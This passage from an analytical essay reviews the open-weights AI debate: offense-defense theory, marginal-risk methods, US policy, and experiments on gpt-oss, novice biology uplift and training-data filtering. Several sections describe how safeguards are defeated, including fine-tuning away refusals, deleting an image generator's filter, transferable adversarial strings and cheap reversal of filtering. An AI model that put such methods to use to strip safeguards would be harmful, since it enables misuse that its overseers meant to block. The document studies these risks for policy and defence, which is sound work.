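The danger in these cases is that the AI obeys. Musk's picture of AI as an extension of an individual's will is reassuring for ordinary citizens but alarming when the individual commands an army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to let outsiders check their models for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent institutions to share the strongest AI capabilities, and governments to avoid depending on one supplier for military AI.

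Open weights would help with only some of this. They would make it harder for a small group to have sole use of an ability, but the group could still run far more copies than anyone else. Publishing the weights would not by itself reveal a well-hidden loyalty, though it would let more people look for one. Anyone with the weights could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The argument therefore shares Altman's worst case but not his remedy. It also doesn't assume that the publisher is disinterested, since the publisher is among the people it warns about. Its weakness is that governments would have to enforce many of the safeguards, and it warns about heads of government too.

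Alex Chalmers has made a broader case for spreading power through institutions. His *When Decentralization Fails* criticizes activists who want local communities to own and govern AI. It is not about open weights, but several of its objections apply to decentralists in general. Chalmers asked who counts as the community and what would stop a well-organized minority from speaking for it. He argued that shared models would still need computers, technical standards and someone to settle disputes, and that small communities can provide none of these by voluntary agreement. He also recalled Marx's charge against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralize it if the process itself needs to be centralized. Barak's data centres are a good modern example of such a process.

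Chalmers then drew on Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and water. She found that lasting arrangements usually let users make the rules and monitor compliance, with higher bodies to settle disputes. Farmers in eastern Spain have shared water this way for almost a thousand years. Each canal's users divide their own supply, and a tribunal that meets every Thursday in Valencia hears disputes between canals. Chalmers wants something like this for AI. Doctors would judge medical tools, insurers would charge more to clinics that ignored the doctors' standards, and public bodies could refuse to buy tools that didn't meet them. National or international authorities would handle problems such as the theft of model weights.

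Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarized Chalmers's position as decentralization within "explicit constitutional guardrails". That is roughly right, but Chalmers was also warning against a single set of rules for everyone, because he wanted AI companies to answer to many authorities at once. He quoted the American founders' principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". This is Altman's counterweight argument with institutions in place of AIs, and its great advantage over the original is that the institutions already exist.

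These institutions have power because they can refuse a product. That matters to a company that wants to sell to hospitals, but not to a company that uses its best AI only for its own research, or to a general with a military system. Professional bodies may also reject a good tool because it threatens their members' income. Chalmers conceded the larger limitation, that no number of such institutions can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a handful of laboratories.

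Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried about that concentration because they expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) they compared it with electricity, which changed the world over decades as factories and households learned to use it. The gradual-progress premise is their main claim, and they support it with evidence about how long organizations take to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They treat control as an engineering problem of monitoring, limits and fail-safes, and give little weight to the idea of one AI suddenly overpowering everyone.

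Narayanan and Kapoor argued for resilience over "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open weights. They argued that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw or successful jailbreak affects everybody. They would put most defences outside the model. A model usually cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email service can detect that the same message, with a suspicious link, went to a million strangers.

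That argument is strong for fraud, where a company stands between the attacker and the victim and can learn from each attempt, but weaker where there is no such intermediary. Slow adoption also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Hospitals, water companies and ministries adopt new tools slowly because of their procedures, budgets and old machines, and a criminal with a downloaded model has none of these constraints. If AI spreads at the pace they expect, many defenders will be among the last to use it well.

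## Theory: when wide access favours defenders

Alexander objected in 2015 that if a careful developer published her work, a careless rival would catch up, which he considered harmful regardless of what the AI could do. Later critics narrowed the objection by asking which kinds of knowledge help attackers more than defenders, and how much harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. The answers depend on conditions that researchers can sometimes check, and a few of those conditions favour open release.

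### A tighter race

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had described the control problem, released *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a technical report in 2016 and published it in the journal Global Policy in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) placed Bostrom's paper and Alexander's essay in the same debate and noted that people within the AI safety community also disagreed about it.

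Bostrom distinguished between openness about a laboratory's source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but he did not list trained weights. He thought that sharing safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about goals, because rivals who expect to gain from the winner's success have less reason to cut corners. He had doubts about publishing code and scientific results, which OpenAI had promised to do.

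He favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. Code costs nearly nothing to copy, so publishing it lets more people use it. A law that forced every developer to publish might reduce investment, since firms would earn less from their ideas, but a single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress. The laboratory could still profit. A mining company, for example, can profit from a new technique even if competitors copy it, because it owns deposits that the technique makes accessible. The laboratory would also attract better staff, since researchers like to build a reputation. Sutskever had given Musk this recruitment argument for openness in January 2016.

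He worried more about the long term. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front when someone builds superhuman AI. A developer with a short lead would have to choose between pausing for safety work and winning, as in Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. The same choice arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

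Bostrom added that a large enough group of competitors will probably include one that goes ahead without safeguards. Suppose each developer near the front has a 5% chance of being that reckless, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With thirty, it is about 79%. The good-majority premise holds in both cases, since each developer is 95% likely to be careful, but a good majority provides little protection when there are thirty.

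Bostrom weighed this against the founders' reason for openness. He quoted Musk's remark to Levy that the best defence was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", and accepted that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits. But he thought that sharing algorithms would shift power towards those who already had computers, and so towards existing governments and wealthy firms. OpenAI's founders reached a similar conclusion about compute in 2017. Bostrom saw some merit in shifting power towards those with computers, because a small group is more likely to stumble on a decisive algorithm than to acquire most of the world's computing power. But if computers were plentiful and only one idea was missing, openness could instead let a small group win by adding that idea to everyone else's.

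He was sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species. He also thought open development might make AIs more alike, so that they failed in the same way. He could imagine AIs with different goals competing for human customers as companies do, but only under a state strong enough to make them obey the law. Without one, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sided with a powerful neighbour in the hope of safety.

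Bostrom tentatively concluded that a closer race was bad on balance for someone who cares most about humanity's long-term survival. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer openness, because it could bring the benefits of AI sooner. He saw a case for being open early and closing later, which was Sutskever's private plan, but he identified its main flaw as the lack of a credible promise to share the final product, since the laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes.

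Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on control being difficult. If developers could make powerful AI safe without delay, losing the chance to pause would matter little, and the lower risk of monopoly would matter much more. He also worried about a world in which control was easy but attack was cheaper than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a destructive microbe and protection was extremely expensive, every additional holder of the technology would make a disaster more likely. He did not work out when attack would be cheaper.

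### Who gains from a publication

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, took up that problem after the quarrel over GPT-2, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Many researchers had defended immediate publication by comparing AI models to software flaws. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that wrote fake news, reasoning that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that such arguments often work for software and asked whether they work for AI.

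They first asked who would have the knowledge without publication. Publishing gives attackers little if they would soon discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another, and the same is true of defenders. They then asked who could use the knowledge. Publication most helps people in what they called a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while code helps less skilled people. Trained weights are especially useful to people who could not pay for the training, so releasing weights may reach many more attackers and defenders than publishing a paper.

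The value to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will work on it, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Software does well on all three counts. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe's other examples were less encouraging. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys separately. Decades of research had still not produced an HIV vaccine. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help others build better bunkers to protect themselves.

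They suspected that attacks using AI would often resemble the lock example more than the software one. Criminals had recently telephoned a company using a synthetic copy of its chief executive's voice, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices. That trust is useful, and nobody can patch it. Software that detects AI output might help, but attackers can train against it. When the Grover team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the detector had more trouble with those that remained. Screening telephone calls would also require someone to listen to them.

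Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in software. Large defenders such as Facebook employed many AI researchers and would probably make the relevant discoveries themselves, whereas a small criminal group would not. They did not count economic growth, scientific progress or public oversight of laboratories, so publication could still be worthwhile even if it harmed security.

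They may have been too pessimistic about the voice fraud. A company can require a second person to approve any large payment, which stops the fraud even if nobody notices that the voice is fake. But each company has to adopt the rule for itself, and small ones may hear of it only after losing money.

### What happens as both sides improve

A widely available model strengthens attackers and defenders at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both increase their efforts in proportion. In the cases they modelled most closely, these increases helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

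Their simplest case is an invasion across a border with ten possible crossing points. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of troops at any point. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads it evenly across the ten points, the attacker concentrates at one, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through. But if each side has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the attacker everywhere.

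Software flaws follow the same pattern. Attackers look for "zero days", flaws that the defenders have not found. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to hold *A*·(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days. When both sides search equally, this number is small at low effort because the attacker finds few flaws, peaks when each side finds half of them, and falls to zero when the defender finds them all.

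Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four conditions that produce this pattern. Fully covering a weak point must stop an attack there, and the defender must be able to cover every point with enough effort. At lower effort, there must be gaps for the attacker to exploit. The attack must also fail overall if it fails at every point. They doubted that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors miss and nobody can build a solid wall of them around a ship. The ship's position therefore gets worse as both sides fire more missiles. If interceptors hit 80% of the time, two attacking missiles get through on average when each side fires ten, and twenty get through when each side fires a hundred.

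### An illustration with twenty flaws

An example with invented figures shows what their result means for open weights. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, an attacker finds each one with probability *p*, and a defender finds and fixes each one with probability *q* before the attacker can use it. A given flaw is usable with probability *p*(1 − *q*). If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))²⁰.

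| Attacker finds (*p*) | Defender finds and fixes (*q*) | Average number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 10% |

When defender and attacker are equally able, the defender is no safer if both find 90% of the flaws than if both find 10%. Equal ability helps the defender only when both find nearly all of them. Zuckerberg promises defenders more compute than attackers, so the last two rows fit his claim better. They support it only if the defender's advantage is large, because a defender who fixes 90% of the flaws is still more likely than not to leave one open to an attacker who finds half.

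To estimate how much more compute the defender needs, suppose that each run of a model has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. Then *n* runs find it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so about 14 runs find half the flaws and about 90 find 99%. A defender who fixes everything it finds therefore needs between six and seven times as many runs as the attacker to reach the last row. A national agency can easily afford that when the attacker is a gang. A small clinic probably can't afford it alone, but defenders can split the runs. If the clinic uses common software, 90 volunteers can each run the model once and share the fixes. This is the strongest form of the good-majority premise, because having more defenders than attackers does protect people when one person's fix protects everybody.

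Releasing a model changes both *p* and *q*. It makes a system safer only if *p*(1 − *q*) falls, so the share of flaws the defender misses must shrink by a larger factor than the share the attacker finds grows. A hospital that fixes only 10% of its flaws, against criminals who find 10%, has a risk of 85%. If a new open model raises the criminals' share to 50% and the hospital's to 90%, the risk falls to 64%. But a large bank might already have fixed 99% of its flaws with a closed model that criminals could not use. The release would raise its risk from about 2% to about 10%. Open release can therefore help defenders who had no good tools while harming those who did.

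Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides often discover the same flaws, and they thought that automated tools might increase this overlap. If an attacker and a defender run the same open model, they may well find many of the same flaws. If the overlap is complete, a defender who runs the model first and fixes everything it finds leaves nothing for an attacker who uses it later. This supports Zuckerberg's wish that everyone have similar models, but it also gives the defender a strong reason to run the model before the public does.

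Slow patching undermines the compute claim most. Suppose the defender finds 99% of the flaws but installs only 60% of the fixes in time. Then *q* is 0.594 rather than 0.99, and against an attacker with *p* = 0.5 the risk rises from 10% to about 99%. More compute for the search would barely help, because the defender already finds nearly all the flaws. The defender needs more technicians, or machines that can be switched off for an update.

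The attacker can also choose its target. If ten hospitals run different software, each at the 10% level in the table, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is open to attack. Real systems also gain new flaws when programmers change them, which Garfinkel and Dafoe left out of their basic model. They thought defence would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

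### Why the result transfers poorly to biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and their conditions suggest why the software result may not carry over. Finding a dangerous pathogen does not protect anyone from it, because developers still have to make a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and give it to a large population, and for some viruses they may not succeed. Extra compute might speed up design but does little to help with manufacturing or with people who refuse the vaccine.

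In the terms of the illustration, the defender's *q* has an upper limit. Suppose there are 20 possible pathogens and society can prepare against only 30% of them, however much compute it uses. If attackers can make 10% of the 20, they have 1.4 usable ones on average. If they can make half, they have 7. The number keeps rising as attackers improve, because the defender can never cover every pathogen. A single successful attack could also kill far more people than a hacked hospital computer would.

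Two things make this picture less bleak. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so *p* may stay low even with a very knowledgeable model. Experiments are needed to measure how much models raise it. Defenders also don't have to prepare for each pathogen separately. Filtering indoor air, as Buterin proposes, works against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified. But such defences take years to build, so an argument for releasing a model now cannot rely on filters that nobody has installed.

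### The case against releasing some models

By 2023 developers were releasing foundation models, which are language models that people can adapt to many purposes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models should not be openly released, "at least initially", until society was better prepared. Elizabeth Seger and many of her co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. They granted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers.

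They used Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to explain why open source software and open models differ. People have a reason to install a patch for ordinary software because it protects them, but a safety update to a model often stops them from doing something. A criminal will therefore keep the old version, and so may an artist whose image generator would no longer draw nudes after the update. Users often fail to install even the patches that benefit them. Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux a year later did not address this difference.

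Seger and colleagues also described how users defeat safeguards. Anyone could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals and also add dangerous skills. Researchers had used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An open release can therefore weaken the safeguards of other companies' closed models. But those companies also learned of the weakness from this research, whereas criminals might have found it without telling them.

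Their cost estimates matter for Meta's claim about compute. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7–3.4 million, but that someone who downloaded it could rent enough hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Running more copies of a model helps a defender in a long search for flaws, but it helps less if the attacker needs only a few good answers. Seger and colleagues suggested that finding one critical vulnerability might be enough to disrupt infrastructure.

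They proposed other ways of getting the benefits of openness. Developers could release a model in stages, give auditors and researchers special access, or pay outsiders who report dangerous behaviour. They wanted someone other than the developer to choose the auditors, which partly answers the complaint that a company will exclude its critics. They also wanted governments to oversee releases, through liability or licences if necessary. None of this gives an ordinary person a model that the developer cannot withdraw, so people who want open weights mainly as protection against the developer will find these substitutes inadequate.

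The paper is weakest on when its warning applies. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be capable enough to cause extreme harm, but they gave no measurement for deciding whether a model had reached that point, so a developer could accept every argument in the paper and still decide that its own model was not yet dangerous.

### Marginal risk, step by step

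Scholars who were more sympathetic to open release asked for that measurement. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the critical question was how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology, and that evidence of added risk was "quite limited". They warned that licensing and liability for users' actions would hurt open developers more than closed ones, because an open developer cannot supervise its users.

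*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the question into a method for assessing marginal risk. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, though a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face and other organizations with an interest in open models. The paper's definition of marginal risk covers only intentional misuse, so it excludes accidents, loss of control and Bostrom's race between developers. A model could add no marginal risk in this sense and still make the race tighter.

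The method adapts the way security engineers analyse threats, according to Stanford HAI, the university institute that summarized the work. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps. To see how they work, suppose a company is about to release an open model, and critics fear that fraudsters will use it to write emails that trick hospital clerks into changing employees' bank details.

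1. Specify the threat. The analyst names the attackers and what they will do, which here means organized fraudsters who send personalized emails to payroll staff. "The model could help criminals" is too vague to test.
2. Analyse the existing risk. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand, copy them from one another or get help from closed chatbots. The analyst estimates how often they succeed.
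3. Analyse the existing defences. Email services block suspicious messages, and some hospitals telephone employees before changing their bank details.
4. Provide evidence of the marginal risk. The analyst compares fraud with the open model to fraud without it. If the emails are no more convincing than before but cost a tenth as much to write, the added risk lies in their number.
5. Analyse how difficult it is to defend against the added risk. A telephone check works however well the email reads, so hospitals that use it may be able to cope. Those that don't would have to adopt it.
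6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate might assume, for example, that fraudsters cannot also imitate the employee's voice on the telephone.

The fifth step keeps the analyst from looking only at the model. For example, a hospital can add a telephone check without restricting downloads. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on this paper, later based much of their case for resilience on that idea.

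Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and scams, and found that earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most cases. They thought the marginal risk was low in some cases where people had experience with older tools, such as software that automatically finds vulnerabilities. The framework also explained why researchers had argued past each other. One group might describe a frightening threat and another describe good defences, each thinking it had answered the other. Their AI Snake Oil post, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, criticized a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for not comparing the risks of open models with those of closed models or web search.

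Weak evidence of a risk does not show that the risk is small, and Kapoor and colleagues asked for better studies rather than declaring open models safe. Their disagreement with Seger and colleagues is largely about what a developer should do while the evidence is missing. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but a mistaken release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, is permanent. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence before release when the possible harm is very large, such as a pandemic, but not much of a reason when the harm is a few more fraudulent emails. Delay can also do harm, for example when a hospital needs a tool this year.

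### The American government's answer in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models whose weights are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, NTIA (2024), published the report on 30 July, a week after Zuckerberg's open letter. Its chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers whether the government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the technology and prepare to respond to specific risks, or accept or promote openness.

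The NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restricting weights "at this time". According to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency analysed marginal risk, meaning the risks that come from open weights in particular rather than from AI in general. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reports that the agency recommended that the government collect evidence and, where appropriate, compel developers to undergo audits and disclose information.

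This decision concerned the models available in 2024. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future models. The agency added that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even if someone could predict exactly what future models would do. NTIA found too little evidence to justify a restriction, so people who cite the report as an official finding that open weights are safe are claiming too much.

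Monitoring is a sensible response to that uncertainty, but nobody can recall released weights, so monitors would have to test models for dangerous abilities before release. NTIA's proposal for compulsory audits could make that possible, whereas watching the market for signs of trouble would come too late.

### Small additions and a rising total

The marginal-risk method also has a problem when people apply it to one release at a time. Each new model adds only a little to the previous one, which by then is part of what attackers already have. Every developer can truthfully report that its release made little difference, even if the releases together made a large one.

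This can happen in the illustration with twenty flaws. Suppose defenders fix 90% of the flaws throughout, while ten open models are released in turn. Each raises the share of flaws that attackers can find by four percentage points, taking it from 10% to 50%. The chance of a usable flaw rises from 18% to 64%, but no single release adds more than about six points. A reviewer who rejected only releases that added ten points or more would approve all ten models.

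Shevlane and Dafoe had answered part of this problem before anyone applied the method to open weights. Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard such claims and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also advised judging a whole family of methods rather than a single paper. For example, some people argued that propagandists would find GPT-2 useless because its text was hard to steer, but later models, including Grover, soon began to remove that weakness.

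Their rule is hard to follow because no single developer decides for the field. If nine comparable models are already available, withholding the tenth does almost nothing for safety and deprives people of a useful tool. Meta could make this argument in April 2026, when it found that existing open models did about as well as Muse Spark on several dangerous tasks. The argument is sound for that one decision, but if every developer followed it, the total could rise without limit. A rule that covered the whole field would need the agreement of developers in several countries, including the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights.

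Kapoor and colleagues did recognize that marginal risk would change as models and defences improved. Two comparisons could deal with much of the problem. One would compare a new model with what is available today, which is the right test for a single release. The other would compare all open models together with what was available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, to show whether the total added risk was growing. If the baseline includes a closed model, it should account for that model's refusals and monitoring, since an attacker cannot use abilities that the developer successfully blocks.

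The total need not rise just because models improve. If defenders in the illustration had gone from fixing 90% of the flaws to fixing 98% over the same ten releases, the chance of a usable flaw would have ended at 18%, where it began. The share of flaws they missed would have fallen to a fifth of what it was, offsetting attackers' fivefold improvement at finding them.

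## Experiments on what open models add for attackers

Researchers can use theory to work out what an attacker's gain from a model would mean for everyone else, but they need experiments to measure that gain. OpenAI ran such an experiment on gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that these rates applied only to the model as released, which a determined attacker would modify before using. They therefore modified gpt-oss themselves and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such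 a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best in-house training methods, which few real attackers could match.

The biology tests used four sets of questions. Some asked the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, some covered practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and some asked for long answers about the stages of a biological attack. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it always refused. The altered model complied and beat the human experts' score, but it still did worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

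The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a "High" rating means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in making a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one set of questions and lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also did roughly three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 when DeepSeek could browse the web.

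The cybersecurity results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but it barely improved and stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, which require a series of steps, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches, rather than because of the hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but not against a live system whose owner is watching.

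OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results supported release. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level, and its internal safety group concluded that the altered versions did not reach it. OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. This is the marginal-risk argument, that someone who wanted this kind of help could already get it by downloading another model.

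Two choices in the comparison bias the results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues tested a special version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker might extract from the public version. But the public o3 does refuse, and OpenAI can ban people who misuse it, so gpt-oss probably added more relative to closed models than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open models, so those models' worst-case abilities were higher than their scores, and gpt-oss looks like a bigger advance over them than it was. The second bias matters more to the decision to release gpt-oss, because OpenAI relied mainly on the comparison with models people could already download.

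The results of one test fit the conclusion less well. On a new set of questions that biologists had written from their own unpublished procedures, gpt-oss beat all the other open models by a clear margin, even before any alteration. The answers were not online, so of the four tests, this was perhaps the best measure of whether a model can help with real laboratory work.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that many small additions could together make open models dangerous, and asked developers to weigh absolute as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit such as High guards against that gradual increase and gives developers the stopping point that Seger and her co-authors had left undefined in 2023. But OpenAI set the limit, ran the tests and wanted to release the model, and a rival with a higher limit, or none, could exceed it. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a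 similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

### Novices in a laboratory

These tests score what a model writes, but acting on it turns out to be difficult. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that ability helps beginners in the lab.

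Earlier public studies had mostly asked people to plan procedures on paper or look up information. The few laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

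The five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference so small that it could easily be chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded against 55.3% without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

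After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices complete the core sequence without AI, that estimate implies that about 9% would with it, with a range of 5% to 16%.

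The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The main result showed no significant difference between the groups, but that is a poor basis for saying that AI makes no difference.

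The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner may not notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because careful handling of cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

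All the models were closed, so this did not test open weights. But the researchers used versions without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, so participants had something closer to a downloaded model than to an ordinary chatbot. The control group was almost exactly the baseline that Zuckerberg proposed in 2024, a person with a search engine. Against that baseline, his claim held up fairly well for beginners using mid-2025 models. The result also slightly supports the good-majority premise, since the few bad users are easier to contain if the model hardly strengthens them.

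Newer models may do better. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released almost four months after the trial ended. Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial for every generation of models would be slow and expensive. Computer-based studies are quicker, but they leave out the stage at which most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, describes a study of 57 novices who worked on written questions and programming tasks.

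### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer that can't control how people use a model might still limit the dangerous information it contains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Unlike monitoring or bans on abusive customers, this safeguard is part of the weights, so it still applies after someone downloads them.

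The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A filter searched the training documents for a list of terms, and its strictest version removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

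The researchers then tested the models with questions on sensitive biology. They first had to repair the test, because choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice version, where blind guessing would score 25%. On a harder version in which the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no visible damage.

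Filtering also lasted longer than earlier methods. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the older safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could therefore disable the older safeguards without meaning to.

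Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user includes in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person who can find that information may not need the model much. This is partly true, but the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had internet access and still struggled to apply what they found. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abusive language. It would probably be hard to use against hacking, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

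O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien's team hoped the data would be the real obstacle, because the sensitive-biology materials they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data were already available.

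Maiwald and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins rather than in sentences. Biologists use these models to design medicines, and developers typically release the weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. This filtering made the models worse at predictions about viruses while leaving their other abilities mostly intact, and it had a larger effect on larger models. But further training restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

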